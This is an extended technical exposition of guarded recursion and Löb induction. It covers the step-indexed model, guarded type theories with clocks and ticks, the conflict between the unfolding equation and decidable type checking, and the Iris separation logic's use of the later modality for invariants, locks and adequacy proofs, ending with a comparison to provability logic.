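A step-indexed proposition P is the special case in which each set has at most one element. The set P(n) has one element if P holds at n and is empty otherwise. The restriction maps exist because P is downward closed. There is no function from ▷⊥ to ⊥, because at index 0 it would have to send ∗ to an element of the empty set.

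Gratzer and Guatto say that the topos behaves like ordinary sets, with some exceptions. One exception is that the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false, does not always hold. It fails for ▷⊥ at index 1, because ▷⊥ holds only at index 0 and its negation, ▷⊥ → ⊥, holds at no index.

The induction that proved the strong Löb rule now constructs a value. Given a function f from ▷X to X, define

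x₀ = f₀(∗), xₙ₊₁ = fₙ₊₁(xₙ).

For the stream of zeros, f puts a 0 in front of the stream that arrives later. So x₀ is the list [0], x₁ is [0, 0], and x₂ is [0, 0, 0]. Because f agrees with the restriction maps, each xₙ is the restriction of xₙ₊₁, and together they form a single value x of type X. This value satisfies x = f (next x), the unfolding equation for the guarded fixed-point operator. It is also the only solution, since the equation determines x₀ and then each later element from the one before it.

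Recursive types can be built the same way. The equation Str = ℕ × ▷Str defines Str(0) as the set of numbers and Str(n + 1) as the set of pairs of a number and an element of Str(n). The construction also works for negative self-reference, as in Nakano's type X = ▷X → A, where X(n) depends only on A and on the sets X(k) with k < n.

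## How does guarded type theory turn the rule into a way of programming?

Guarded type theories are programming languages that include the strong Löb rule as an operator. Programmers write the delays with three constants:

- **next : A → ▷A** delays a value that is available now.
- **⊛ : ▷(A → B) → ▷A → ▷B** applies a function that arrives later to an input that arrives later.
- **löb : (▷A → A) → A** is the guarded fixed-point operator.

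Two equations describe how they compute:

next g ⊛ next x = next (g x)

löb f = f (next (löb f))

The second is the unfolding equation, with löb in place of fix.

### Programming with streams

The type of guarded streams satisfies Str A ≅ A × ▷Str A. The operation cons : A → ▷Str A → Str A builds a stream, and head : Str A → A and tail : Str A → ▷Str A take it apart. The constant stream of a is

const a = löb (λr. cons a r),

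where r : ▷Str A is the stream we are defining. It unfolds to cons a (next (const a)).

The function map applies a function g to every element of a stream:

map g = löb (λr. λs. cons (g (head s)) (r ⊛ tail s)).

Here r is the finished map g, available one step from now. Its type is ▷(Str A → Str B), so we can apply it under the ▷ to tail s, but not directly to s. The result has type ▷Str B, as cons requires.

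Now we can define the stream 0, 1, 2, … as 0 followed by the result of adding 1 to every element of the stream itself. Let m be the function map (λx. x + 1), and define nats = löb (λr. cons 0 (next m ⊛ r)). The first three elements unfold as follows:

1. nats = cons 0 (next m ⊛ next nats) = cons 0 (next (m nats)).
2. m nats = cons (0 + 1) (next m ⊛ tail nats) = cons 1 (next (m (m nats))).
3. m (m nats) = cons (1 + 1) (next m ⊛ tail (m nats)) = cons 2 (next (m (m (m nats)))).

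We would have to write the definition that hangs, "0, followed by this stream without its first element", as löb (λr. cons 0 (next tail ⊛ r)). Since tail has type Str ℕ → ▷Str ℕ, the term next tail ⊛ r has type ▷▷Str ℕ. But cons takes a ▷Str ℕ, so the definition fails to type-check. No general function from ▷▷A to ▷A exists that could fix it.

The function filter, which keeps only the elements that pass a test, fails for a similar reason. If the first element doesn't pass, filter has to return the filtered tail, but that has type ▷Str A and filter must return a Str A now. If no element ever passed, filter would search forever.

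A program that may run forever can still have a type, if the type allows the result to be delayed. Let D A ≅ A + ▷D A, so that a value of D A is either a result now or another value of D A later. In *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion* (2013), Atkey and McBride use such a type for the Collatz function, which halves an even number n and replaces an odd n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. The function has this type without a proof that it always reaches 1, because each recursive call adds a ▷.

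### Compared with syntactic checks

The syntactic checks in Agda and Rocq also reject filter, but they can't make use of what a programmer knows about a function's inputs. Atkey and McBride's example is a function that merges two streams:

merge f s t = f (head s) (head t) (merge f (tail s) (tail t)).

For now, tail s is an ordinary stream without a ▷. The definition contains no constructor, so a syntactic check rejects it. Some inputs f do make it hang, such as the function that returns its third input unchanged, but many others are harmless.

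Danielsson's *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages* gives a way around such checks. The programmer defines a small language for the problem as a data type and writes the program in that language. For merge, f would return instructions for building the stream, and merge would carry them out. Atkey and McBride object that it is hard to find one type of instructions that covers every harmless f, and that merge turns from a one-line definition into an interpreter.

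Giving f the guarded type ℕ → ℕ → ▷Str ℕ → Str ℕ is enough for merge to type-check, with its recursive call written using ⊛. The f that returns its third input does not have this type, because that input has type ▷Str ℕ, not the required Str ℕ.

### Why one ▷ is too strict

Guarded types also reject some programs that work. One example is the function that keeps every second element of a stream, turning s₀, s₁, s₂, … into s₀, s₂, s₄, …. After producing s₀, it has to call itself one step later on the stream that starts with s₂. That stream has type ▷▷Str A, so it is available only after two steps, but the call needs it after one.

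In the topos of trees, the second element of the output can't depend on s₂, the third element of the input, so no other definition would work either. *Guarded Computational Type Theory* (Sterling and Harper, 2018) calls a function causal if it needs to read at most one input element for each output element it writes. Every function from guarded streams to guarded streams is causal.

We could give the output a slower type, Slow A ≅ A × ▷▷Slow A, which has one element every two steps. The function then type-checks, but its result is no longer a Str A, so we can't pass it to map. Adrien Guatto extended this idea in 2018 with a generalised modality that can rescale time by any well-behaved function. The modality ▷ is the special case that shifts time by one step.

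A second problem arises with functions that return finite data, such as take n s, which should return the first n elements of s as an ordinary list. After the first element, it has to call itself on tail s, but tail s is only available later and the list must be complete now.

### Clocks

Atkey and McBride's solution is to distinguish a stream under construction from a finished one. They attach a clock variable κ to each delay. The type ▷κA contains values that arrive one step later on the clock κ, and Strκ A ≅ A × ▷κ(Strκ A) is the type of streams under construction on that clock. A finished stream has the type

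Stream A = ∀κ. Strκ A,

which means that it is a stream on every clock. We write Λκ.e for a value defined for every clock κ, and e[κ] for its instance at a particular clock. There is one new operation:

force : (∀κ.▷κA) → ∀κ.A.

The step-indexed model shows why force is sound. An element of ∀κ.A is an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … with a value of A at every index, where each value is the restriction of the next. An element of ∀κ.▷κA is a sequence ∗, x₀, x₁, …, because ▷ shifts every value by one place. Force drops the ∗, which leaves an element of ∀κ.A.

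With force, we can remove the first element of a finished stream and get another finished stream:

rest s = force (Λκ. tail (s[κ])).

We can also read its first element. The term Λκ. head (s[κ]) has type ∀κ.A, and if κ doesn't occur in A, this is the same as A. Call the result first s. The function that keeps every second element is then

λs. Λκ. löb (λr. λt. cons (first t) (r ⊛ next (rest (rest t)))) s.

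The input t is a finished stream, so we can remove two elements from it at once. We are still building the output on the clock κ, and the recursive call r is delayed on κ. The function take works the same way.

Clocks also distinguish functions that give the same result on every finished stream. For example, a function map₂ could compute the same result as map but read two elements before it writes two. Replacing map with map₂ in the definition of nats makes the program hang, because only the 0 is available when map₂ tries to read a second element. Atkey and McBride's system gives map the type (ℕ → ℕ) → Strκ ℕ → Strκ ℕ for every κ, but map₂ requires a finished stream as its input, so nats type-checks with map but not with map₂.

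The operation force is useful for finite data too. A circular program can replace every number in a tree with the smallest one in a single pass, by feeding the minimum back into the same pass that computes it. In Atkey and McBride's version, the pass takes a minimum that arrives later, and returns the minimum now and the new tree later. The fixed-point operator supplies the returned minimum as the pass's input, and force removes the remaining ▷ from the new tree's type. The types guarantee that the program terminates.

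### When the elimination is sound

We may form Λκ.e only if κ does not occur in the types of the variables that e uses from outside. Without this condition, a variable x : ▷κA would give the following:

1. Λκ.x : ∀κ.▷κA
2. force (Λκ.x) : ∀κ.A
3. (force (Λκ.x))[κ] : A

This would be a function from ▷κA to A, and löb would turn it into a value of every type. The condition has the same purpose as the restriction on Nakano's rule for removing a ▷, and it also limits how much clocks could help an agent trust its successors.

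Atkey and McBride also forbade instantiating a value of type ∀κ.A at a clock that already occurs in A. In their model, a type with two clocks was in effect a grid of sets, with one index for each clock, and nothing in the grid correctly represented the case where both clocks are the same. In systems with richer types, this condition made it unclear whether one could still replace a variable with a term of the same type. Bizjak and Møgelberg (2015), in *A model of guarded recursion with clock synchronisation*, showed that the condition is unnecessary. Their model adds a separate sequence of sets for the case where the clocks coincide, with maps into it from the diagonal of the grid.

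### Ticks and proofs

Proofs about guarded programs also use löb, but they are awkward to write with ⊛. Clocked Type Theory introduces ticks, which are variables that each stand for one time step on a clock. *The clocks they are adjunctions* (2018) describes ▷κA as a special kind of function type from ticks on κ to A. The term λα.e is a delayed value, and applying a delayed value d to a tick α, written d[α], gives its value at that tick. The delayed part of map becomes λα. (r[α]) (tail s [α]).

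We can apply d to a tick α only if d doesn't depend on α or on anything introduced after α. Otherwise λα. x[α][α] could use one tick twice to turn an x of type ▷▷A into a value of type ▷A.

Types can mention ticks as well, so a type can describe a value that hasn't arrived yet. *Modelling Recursion and Probabilistic Choice in Guarded Type Theory* (2024) uses this to state an extensionality principle: two delayed values are equal if the values they deliver at each tick are equal. Together with löb, the principle lets us prove that mapping the identity function id over a stream changes nothing:

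1. By löb, we may assume a delayed proof r that map id t = t for every stream t.
2. Take any stream s. By the unfolding equation, map id s has the same head as s, and its tail is λα. map id (tail s [α]).
3. At each tick α, r[α] proves that map id (tail s [α]) = tail s [α].
4. By extensionality, the two tails are equal, and so are the streams.

### The conflict with type checking

This proof takes place in a dependent type theory, where types may contain programs. For example, a type can describe lists of length n, where n is any program that computes a number. A list of length 2 + 1 should also count as a list of length 3, so the type checker has to compare programs. It treats two programs as the same if they are definitionally equal, meaning that the built-in rules of computation make them equal. Other equations are propositional, meaning that the user has to supply a proof to use them.

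If the unfolding equation is definitional, a checker that keeps unfolding löb may never stop. Gratzer and Birkedal (2022), in *A stratified approach to Löb induction*, prove that no cleverer algorithm can avoid the problem. Definitional equality is undecidable in any guarded type theory that meets three conditions:

- The unfolding equation holds by definition.
- There is a type S with a definitional isomorphism S ≅ ℕ × ▷S.
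- If next a and next b are definitionally equal, for a and b without free variables, then so are a and b.

They note that every guarded type theory in the literature satisfies the third condition, surprising as it may look.

Their proof turns a function f from numbers to numbers into the stream f(0), f(1), f(2), …. They state that two such streams are definitionally equal exactly when the two functions agree on every number, which no algorithm can decide in general. This is too strong, because functions can agree on every number without their streams being definitionally equal. A derivation of equality is finite and can't always cover infinitely many numbers. But the conclusion still holds, by a narrower example. Given a program that answers 0 or 1 if it finishes, we can build a stream with a 0 for each step the program runs, followed by endless copies of its answer. If the answer is 0, finitely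 many unfoldings make this stream equal to const 0, and if the answer is 1, the streams differ. An algorithm for definitional equality would therefore always finish and would separate the programs that answer 0 from those that answer 1, which computability theory rules out.

Simply making the equation propositional also causes a problem, because the type theory loses canonicity. A type theory has canonicity if every program of type ℕ without free variables is definitionally equal to a numeral, such as 0 or 17. This guarantees that programs can run. If löb never unfolds by definition, head (const 3) gets stuck instead of computing to 3.

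### Two theories instead of one

Gratzer and Birkedal's solution is to use two theories, a static one for checking programs and a dynamic one for running them.

In the **static theory**, the unfolding equation is only propositional. The rest of the theory is an existing type theory with modalities. Gratzer had already proved normalisation for it, meaning that every program has a normal form that an algorithm can compute and compare with others. Adding löb and its equation as constants without computation rules preserves normalisation, so type checking is decidable, but canonicity fails.

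The **dynamic theory** adds the unfolding equation as a definitional equality. This makes type checking undecidable, but everything derivable in the static theory remains derivable. A programmer can therefore check a program in the static theory and run it in the dynamic one without rechecking it.

For the dynamic theory, Gratzer and Birkedal prove guarded canonicity, which allows evaluation only to a limited depth. Ordinary canonicity would be too weak because it would not cover values under a ▷, and fully evaluating a stream would never end. To run a program of type ▷ⁿℕ, they place it under an assumption that amounts to ▷ⁿ⁺¹⊥, meaning that everything collapses after n + 1 steps. Evaluation then produces a numeral under n delays. All values are equal beyond the collapse, so there is nothing left to compute. The number of steps before the collapse acts as fuel. Guatto's earlier result also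 used fuel, but it relied on a fixed way of executing programs, while guarded canonicity depends only on which programs are equal.

Gratzer and Birkedal tested whether the static theory is practical by using it to encode the operations of a synchronous programming language, in which streams produce values at different rates. One of their programs defines the stream of natural numbers. It is laborious to verify in the static theory that the stream's second element is 1, but in the dynamic theory the element computes to 1. This result also holds in standard models of the static theory, such as the topos of trees. Gratzer and Birkedal conjecture that the static theory can always prove such results itself, but the question is open.

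### Other remedies

Clocked Type Theory lets löb unfold only at the outermost level of a program. According to *The clocks they are adjunctions*, Bahr and colleagues proved canonicity and strong normalisation (evaluation always terminates) for it. But Gratzer and Birkedal say this version lacks important reasoning principles. They report that canonicity and decidable type checking were still conjectures for a complete version in 2022. They also doubt that the limited unfolding helps much in practice. The Agda implementation leaves it out and adds löb as an axiom, and people have still used that implementation to formalise substantial arguments.

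Sterling and Harper give up decidable type checking. In their theory, a type specifies how an untyped program behaves, and a program has the type if it meets the specification. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program does, so the user has to prove it. In return, fixed points compute without restrictions, and canonicity holds for basic types such as the Booleans. The version of Clocked Type Theory in *Multi-clocked Guarded Recursion Beyond ω* (2025) also gives up decidable type checking, because it has extensional identity types, which turn every provable equation into a definitional one.

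Gratzer took a different approach in 2025 with a system called Gatsby, which derives löb instead of adding it. The derivation starts from the statement "▷ⁿ⊥ holds for some n". In the step-indexed model, this is true at every index, although no single n works for all of them. Given the statement, every function f from ▷A to A has a fixed point, by induction on n:

- If n = 0, we have a contradiction, and everything follows.
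- If ▷ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds, then ▷ⁿ⊥ holds later, so by the induction hypothesis f has a fixed point later. Call this delayed value y. Then f y is a fixed point now.

Making the statement an axiom would again break decidable type checking. Gatsby instead derives löb for the accessible types, those for which assuming the statement adds no new values. With one extra rule about modalities, these include the numbers and Booleans, and the usual ways of building types preserve accessibility. Canonicity and normalisation have not been proved yet. In his paper's abstract, Gratzer says only that the system does not immediately rule them out, and in his slides he speaks of "good evidence" for them.

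The most recent system avoids the conflict by leaving out dependent types. In *Garlene*, Stepanenko, Bahr and Møgelberg (2026) embed a small guarded language in the proof assistant Lean. This language's types contain no programs, so type checking never has to evaluate one, and löb unfolds only inside proofs. They built it because no major proof assistant supports guarded recursion directly, and Guarded Cubical Agda, the main implementation of Clocked Type Theory, no longer has a maintainer.

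A user of Garlene starts a proof by Löb induction with one command, which adds the goal, under a ▷, to the assumptions. The user can then turn finished theorems in the guarded language into ordinary Lean theorems about the topos of trees. At that point Garlene allows the step from a valid ▷P to P. Stepanenko and colleagues used this step to prove an adequacy theorem for a small programming language with recursion. The final theorem is about how programs in that language run and mentions neither ▷ nor the topos.

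## How is Löb induction used in Iris to verify real programs?

Iris is a framework in Rocq for proving programs correct, including concurrent programs, whose threads run at the same time and share memory. It uses the strong Löb rule to verify recursive functions, and ▷ to avoid a paradox that would otherwise arise when threads share resources.

### Separation logic

Iris is a separation logic, so its propositions can carry permission to use part of the memory. For example, ℓ ↦ v means that memory location ℓ contains the value v, and it gives permission to read and change ℓ. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for separate resources. Only one part of a program can have the permission for ℓ at a time, so ℓ ↦ v ∗ ℓ ↦ w is a contradiction.

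Spies (2025), in *Shaking Up the Foundations of Modern Separation Logic*, explains why separation logic suits large programs. Suppose that running a program in a state where P holds leads to a state where Q holds. Then running it in a state where P ∗ R holds leads to one where Q ∗ R holds, because the program has no permission to touch the resources of R. We can therefore verify each part of a program by looking only at the memory it uses.

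Iris extends this idea to other resources, including ghost state, which exists only in the proof and records facts such as which thread holds a lock. Propositions that carry no exclusive permission are persistent, so a proof may copy them freely.

### One ▷ for each program step

The central proposition in Iris is the weakest precondition, wp e {Φ}. It means that the program e never crashes, and that if e finishes with a value v, then Φ(v) holds. Iris defines it by guarded recursion. Without the parts about memory, ghost state and new threads, the definition is:

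- If e is a value v, then wp e {Φ} is Φ(v).
- Otherwise, wp e {Φ} means that e can take a step, and that ▷ wp e′ {Φ} holds for every program e′ that this step can produce.

The program e′ may be larger than e or identical to it, so we can't define wp by induction on the program. The ▷ makes the definition valid anyway.

The definition gives a rule for steps that don't involve memory. If e steps to e′, then wp e {Φ} follows from ▷ wp e′ {Φ}. Reading and writing memory have similar rules. Suppose we have a hypothesis ▷H and want to prove wp e {Φ}. After one step of the program, the goal is ▷ wp e′ {Φ}. As in LSLR, we can remove the ▷ from both the hypothesis and the goal. So each step of the program lets us remove one ▷ from our hypotheses.

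### A recursive function, line by line

Spies illustrates Löb induction with a search that may never end:

first p n = if p n then n else first p (n + 1).

Assume that if p n finishes, it returns true exactly when n has some property φ. We want to show that if first p n finishes, it returns the smallest number ≥ n that has property φ. Let Φₙ(m) mean that m ≥ n, φ(m) holds, and φ(k) fails for every k with n ≤ k < m. Let H be the specification "for every n, wp (first p n) {Φₙ}".

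Ordinary induction on n doesn't work, because the recursive call is on a larger number. The proof by Löb induction, adapted slightly from Spies, is:

1. To prove H, assume ▷H.
2. Take any n. The call first p n takes a step to the body of the function, so the goal becomes ▷ wp (if p n then n else first p (n + 1)) {Φₙ}.
3. Remove the ▷ from the goal and from ▷H. We can now use H.
4. Run p n. If it finishes, it returns true if φ(n) holds and false otherwise.
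5. If it returns true, the program returns n. Then Φₙ(n) holds, because φ(n) holds and there is no k with n ≤ k < n.
6. If it returns false, the program continues with first p (n + 1). By H, any result m satisfies Φₙ₊₁(m).
7. Since φ(n) fails, Φₙ₊₁(m) implies Φₙ(m).

Step 6 uses the statement we are trying to prove. This is safe because the function has already taken a step by then.

The proof for a function that calls itself twice, such as Fibonacci, uses the Löb hypothesis twice. But a weakest precondition may carry permissions, so we can't copy it in general. For instance, from ℓ ↦ v we can prove a weakest precondition for reading ℓ that returns the permission afterwards. If we could copy that weakest precondition, we could read ℓ twice and get two copies of an exclusive permission. Spies therefore proves a persistent version of the specification, which makes the Löb hypothesis persistent,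 and so copyable, too.

*The Iris 4.5 Reference* (2026) derives the strong Löb rule from P → ▷P and guarded recursive definitions, much as Nakano did in his calculus. Spies notes that recursive functions don't strictly require step-indexing, since other methods, such as coinduction, can also handle programs that may run forever. A stronger reason for using ▷ in Iris is the way Iris treats shared resources.

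### Invariants and the paradox without ▷

Two threads that share a lock both need access to the same memory location, but only one of them can have exclusive permission. Iris solves this with an invariant, written inv(P), which means that P holds from now on. The invariant is persistent, so every thread can have a copy. A thread may open it during a single atomic step, which no other thread can interrupt. The thread can use the resources in P during that step, but it must restore P by the end.

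Iris's invariants are impredicative, meaning P can be any proposition, including one that mentions inv(P) itself. This allows a general specification for locks that protect any P, even if P describes other locks. It also creates a circularity like the one Appel and colleagues found in their worlds. A proposition describes resources, the resources include a record of all invariants, and this record contains propositions. Iris resolves this by storing each proposition under a ▷, so opening inv(P) gives only ▷P.

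The Iris project shows that the logic would be inconsistent if opening inv(P) gave P. The proof starts with a simpler device, propositions stored under names. Suppose that these three rules hold:

- We can create a new name γ and store a proposition under it, and this proposition may mention γ.
- The fact that γ stores P is persistent.
- If γ stores P and γ stores Q, then P and Q are equivalent.

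Let A(γ) be the proposition "γ stores a false proposition". Create a name γ that stores A(γ). Then:

1. Suppose A(γ) is true. Then γ stores some false proposition P.
2. Since γ also stores A(γ), P and A(γ) are equivalent.
3. So A(γ) is false, which contradicts the supposition. This proves that A(γ) is false.
4. Hence γ stores a false proposition, namely A(γ), so A(γ) is true.

This is a version of the liar paradox. In Iris the third rule gives only ▷(P ↔ Q), so step 2 shows only that P and A(γ) are equivalent later. We can then derive ▷⊥ from A(γ), but not ⊥. Deriving ▷⊥ doesn't refute A(γ), because ▷⊥ is true at index 0, so the argument stops before step 4.

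The Iris project extends the paradox to invariants by using them to build such names. Each γ comes with a "start" token, which we can exchange for a "finished" token. The two can't exist together, and we can copy the finished token. "γ stores P" now means that there is an invariant containing either the start token, or both the finished token and P.

Suppose γ stores both P and Q in this sense, and P is true. We open the first invariant. If it contains the start token, we exchange that for a finished token and put P in with it. In either case, we keep a copy of the finished token. The second invariant then can't contain the start token, so it must contain Q. If opening an invariant gave its contents without a ▷, we could prove Q from P and, in the same way, P from Q. This is close enough to the third rule to reproduce the contradiction.

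### Verifying a lock

Opening an invariant leaves the user with ▷P when the proof usually needs P. Somers, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Blocks for Step-Indexed Program Logics*, show the standard ways to remove the ▷ by verifying a spin lock. The lock is a memory location lk that contains false when the lock is free and true when a thread holds it. To acquire the lock, a thread runs

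acquire lk = if CAS lk false true then else acquire lk.

CAS (compare-and-swap) checks whether lk contains false and, if so, changes it to true, in one atomic step. It returns whether it succeeded. If it fails, the thread tries again.

Let P be the proposition that the lock protects. The lock's invariant is "lk ↦ b for some b, and if b is false, then P also holds". The specification of acquire is that a thread has P when the function finishes. The proof is:

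1. By Löb induction, assume the specification of acquire under a ▷.
2. Open the invariant for the CAS step. This gives its contents under a ▷.
3. Move the ▷ inwards, past "for some b" and the separating conjunction. For some b, we now have ▷(lk ↦ b) and, if b is false, ▷P.
4. Remove the ▷ from lk ↦ b, which CAS needs immediately.
5. If b is false, CAS changes it to true. The invariant no longer has to contain P, so the thread keeps ▷P. The program's next step evaluates the "if", and this removes the ▷ from P.
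6. If b is true, CAS changes nothing, and we close the invariant again. The next step removes the ▷ from the Löb hypothesis, which then covers the recursive call.

Step 4 can remove a ▷ without a program step because lk ↦ b is timeless, meaning its truth does not depend on the step index. Propositions that contain no ▷, invariant or weakest precondition are typically timeless. Even for these, ▷P → P can fail at index 0, where ▷P is always true. The Iris project therefore defines P to be timeless if ▷P implies "▷⊥ or P", where ▷⊥ is true only at index 0. Iris builds this exception into its rules for updating ghost state, so users can normally ignore it.

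### Later credits

Sometimes a program takes its steps before the unwanted ▷ appears. Somers and colleagues give the example of a lock built in two layers. The inner lock protects nothing, but acquiring it gives the thread a token, Locked. The outer lock adds an invariant containing either Locked or P. After acquiring the inner lock, a thread opens this invariant, puts Locked in and takes ▷P out. But acquire has already finished, so no step is left to remove the ▷.

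Spies and colleagues introduced later credits for this purpose in 2022. Each program step produces a credit, written £1. A proof can keep the credit and spend it at any later point to turn ▷P into P. If the specification of the inner acquire returns £1 along with Locked, the outer proof can use that credit to obtain P.

Credits don't make ▷P → P a general rule, because they are resources we can't copy, and the program has to take a step to produce each new one. The number of steps the program has taken therefore limits how many ▷s we can remove this way.

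### The physical-step modality

Removing one ▷ per program step may still not be enough. Somers and colleagues consider a queue stored as a linked list, which they describe with a recursive proposition that adds a ▷ at each node. In a queue of length k, the last node is under k copies of ▷. The operation that adds an element goes straight to the last node and takes the same number of steps however long the queue is, so removing one ▷ per step does not get the proof to that node when the queue is long. For this simple queue, we could avoid the ▷s by defining the proposition by ordinary recursion on the list. But Somers and colleagues use the queue as a model for the message channels in Actris, an Iris-based framework for programs that communicate by messages. Those channels follow protocols that may be recursive, so there may be nothing to recurse on.

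Flexible step-indexing solves this by letting the number of removable ▷s grow as the program runs. Time receipts record a lower bound on how many steps the program has taken. Building a queue of length k takes at least k steps, so the proof can store a receipt for k with the queue. When the program next takes a step, the receipt lets the proof remove k + 1 copies of ▷, which is enough to reach the last node.

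Several Iris projects had implemented credits and receipts differently, which made proofs hard to share. The definition of wp had also become complicated because it had to count steps explicitly. Somers and colleagues move the counting into a new modality. Applied to a statement P, it means "P holds after the next physical step", where a physical step is a step of the actual program. The definition of wp then has one physical-step modality where it originally had one ▷. When proving a statement under this modality, a user with a receipt for n can remove 1 + f(n) copies of ▷ and receives new credits and receipts. The function f can vary between proofs. The queue proof uses f(n) = n, while Perennial, a framework for verifying systems that must survive crashes, uses f(n) = 10n.

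Two physical-step modalities in a row don't reduce to one, just as ▷▷P doesn't reduce to ▷P. Somers and colleagues show that even a rule that consumed a time receipt to reduce two to one would be unsound. Receipts can multiply with each step, so a proof could use the rule repeatedly to remove any number of ▷s in a single step.

### From a proof in Iris to a fact about the program

So far, everything we have proved about a program is a statement in Iris, and its meaning depends on step indices. The adequacy theorem connects these statements to what the program does when it runs. Let φ be a property of values stated in Rocq without using Iris. Suppose we prove wp e {φ} in Iris, and e becomes e′ after n steps. Then either e′ can take another step, or e′ is a value that satisfies φ.

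The case where e′ is a value v shows how the indices disappear. With one ▷ per step and no ghost state, the proof is:

1. Unfold the definition of wp along the n steps of the run. Each step adds one ▷, so Iris proves ▷ⁿφ(v).
2. Iris's rules are sound for its step-indexed model, so ▷ⁿφ(v) holds there at every index, and in particular at n.
3. By the definition of ▷, φ(v) holds at index 0.
4. Since φ(v) is an ordinary Rocq statement, the model makes it true either at every index or at none. So φ(v) is true.

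Steps 2 to 4 are reasoning in Rocq about Iris's model. They can't take place in Iris, because ▷P → P is not a general rule there. The Iris project states the logic's consistency in a similar form: for every n, Iris does not prove ▷ⁿ⊥. Showing that Iris doesn't prove ⊥ isn't enough, because Iris has no rule that derives ⊥ from ▷ⁿ⊥.

With the physical-step modality, each step can contribute many ▷s. Somers and colleagues convert them all into later credits and compute how many credits the whole run needs. This number may be very large, but it is finite because the run is finite. They can then apply an earlier theorem by Spies and colleagues, which establishes that φ(v) is true if a finite number of credits is enough to prove it in Iris.

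The final result is a Rocq theorem about the program and the rules of its programming language. Iris and its model are also defined in Rocq, so anyone who trusts Rocq can accept the result without separately trusting Iris.

### Why finite indices don't prove termination

The adequacy theorem doesn't say that the program finishes. Consider the function loop = loop. We can prove wp (loop) {⊥} in Iris:

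1. By Löb induction, assume ▷ wp (loop) {⊥}.
2. The program takes one step and becomes loop again, so the goal is ▷ wp (loop) {⊥}.
3. This is the assumption.

The result is true because it requires ⊥ to hold only if the loop finishes, which it never does. Similarly, an agent that always postpones its task never reaches a point where it has broken its promise to do it later.

Step-indexing suits safety properties, such as never crashing, because a program that violates one does so after finitely many steps, and a large enough index is enough to expose the violation. Termination is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. Only an infinite run violates it, so no finite index exposes the violation.

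An Iris proof that a program finishes within n steps for some n may not give us a particular n, because "P(n) holds for some n" can be true at every index without any single n working for all of them. One example is "▷ⁿ⊥ holds for some n", from which Gratzer derived the Löb operator. Iris lacks what Spies calls the existential property: if the logic proves that P(n) holds for some n, it also proves P(n) for a particular n.

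Transfinite Iris, which Spies and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses ordinals as indices. The ordinals begin with the natural numbers and continue with ω, which is larger than every natural number, then ω + 1 and so on. In this model, ▷P holds at an index if P holds at every smaller index. Then ▷ⁿ⊥ fails at ω for every natural number n, so "▷ⁿ⊥ holds for some n" also fails there and is no longer valid.

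The Löb rule remains sound, by induction on ordinals, so the proof about loop would still work with the usual definition of wp. Because the new indices alone don't make the logic suitable for proving termination, Transfinite Iris has separate program logics for liveness, which restrict when a proof may remove a ▷. Among other examples, Spies uses them to prove that programs in a language with asynchronous channels terminate.

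With transfinite indices, ▷ no longer commutes with "for some" or with the separating conjunction. For example, "later, ▷ⁿ⊥ holds for some n" is true at ω because we can choose a different n at each smaller index, but "for some n, ▷ⁿ⊥ holds later" is false at ω because one n would have to work at all the smaller indices. Step 3 of the spin lock proof used both commuting rules. Somers and colleagues report that many Iris projects depend on these rules, and that transfinite indices have seen little use for this reason.

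Alternatively, an invariant can store a description of P's syntax instead of P itself. This removes the circularity, so invariants no longer need ▷, and researchers have used the method to prove liveness properties. However, it cannot support some specifications that rely on impredicative invariants.

### A smaller foundation

Constructing a model of Iris is difficult because propositions and resources depend on each other. Iris solves the resulting equation with a theory of spaces in which two elements can be equal for n steps without being fully equal. This theory is hard to learn and hard to port to other proof assistants. Foo, Nguyen and Chin (2026) present a simpler construction in *Iris on Indirection Theory*. They rebuilt Iris's base logic, the small core from which Iris derives invariants and weakest preconditions, in the proof assistant Lean.

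Their starting point is Indirection Theory, which Hobor, Dockins and Appel introduced in 2010. It defines propositions in levels:

- At level 0, there is a single trivial proposition.
- At level n + 1, a proposition is a pair. It consists of a proposition of level n and a predicate on resources that store propositions of level n.

This is an ordinary recursive definition, because each level uses only the one below. A resource can "age" from level n + 1 to level n, which replaces every proposition stored in it with the first part of its pair. ▷P holds for a resource if P holds for it after any positive number of agings. The Löb rule is then induction on the level.

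Earlier systems based on Indirection Theory supported only limited kinds of stored propositions. Foo and colleagues show that the theory itself does not impose this limit, by letting users choose which resources the levels contain. Their development takes under 1,700 lines, compared with about 60,000 for Iris-Lean, a direct port of Iris to Lean, though part of the difference comes from Iris-Lean's tools for interactive proofs, which the new development lacks. The original core of Indirection Theory took only 400 lines, but it included no base logic. Foo and colleagues leave later credits and the physical-step modality for future work.

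They tested their logic by building an Iris-style program logic on it and verifying several small concurrent and higher-order programs. One is Landin's knot, in which a memory location contains a function that reads the same location and calls the function stored there, so it calls itself without a recursive definition. The proof puts the location in an invariant and uses Löb induction to show that the function meets its specification.

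### Use in practice

Researchers also apply Iris to much larger programs. The Iris project lists publications on a verified parallel scheduler for the programming language OCaml 5 (2026), the high-performance transaction library vMVCC (2023), and Grove, a library for verifying distributed systems (2023). RefinedRust uses Iris to verify Rust programs.

People who write these proofs may not always notice the step indices. Spies says that many of his own applications use step-indexing implicitly, because Iris's invariants hide it.

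## Is "later" a kind of provability?

Some intuitionistic theories of arithmetic have provability predicates that satisfy every law of guarded recursion, and in one of these theories the predicate satisfies no other general laws. The later modality isn't provability in ordinary arithmetic, though, because it satisfies P → ▷P, while the provability box of Peano arithmetic doesn't satisfy P → □P.

### The two sets of laws

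Löb's theorem is a rule: if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. Arithmetic also proves a version of the theorem about itself, the Löb axiom:

□(□P → P) → □P.

It follows from the first six lines of Löb's proof, which hold for every P and end with □ψ → □P.

1. Assume □(□P → P).
2. Line 6 is a theorem, so by necessitation □(□ψ → □P).
3. By distributivity, steps 1 and 2 give □(□ψ → P).
4. Since ψ is provably equivalent to □ψ → P, this gives □ψ.
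5. By line 6 again, □P.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that every general law of □ that Peano arithmetic proves follows, in classical logic, from necessitation, distributivity, internal necessitation and the Löb axiom. Visser and Zoethout (2018) note in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* that even Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms are stronger, has the same provability logic, as long as it proves no false statement of the simple kind "some number passes this check".

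The table compares these laws with those of ▷ in guarded logics.

| Law, for every P | □ in Peano arithmetic | ▷ in guarded logics |
|---|---|---|
| Internal necessitation: □P → □□P | yes | yes |
| Löb axiom: □(□P → P) → □P | yes | yes |
| Completeness principle: P → □P | no | yes |
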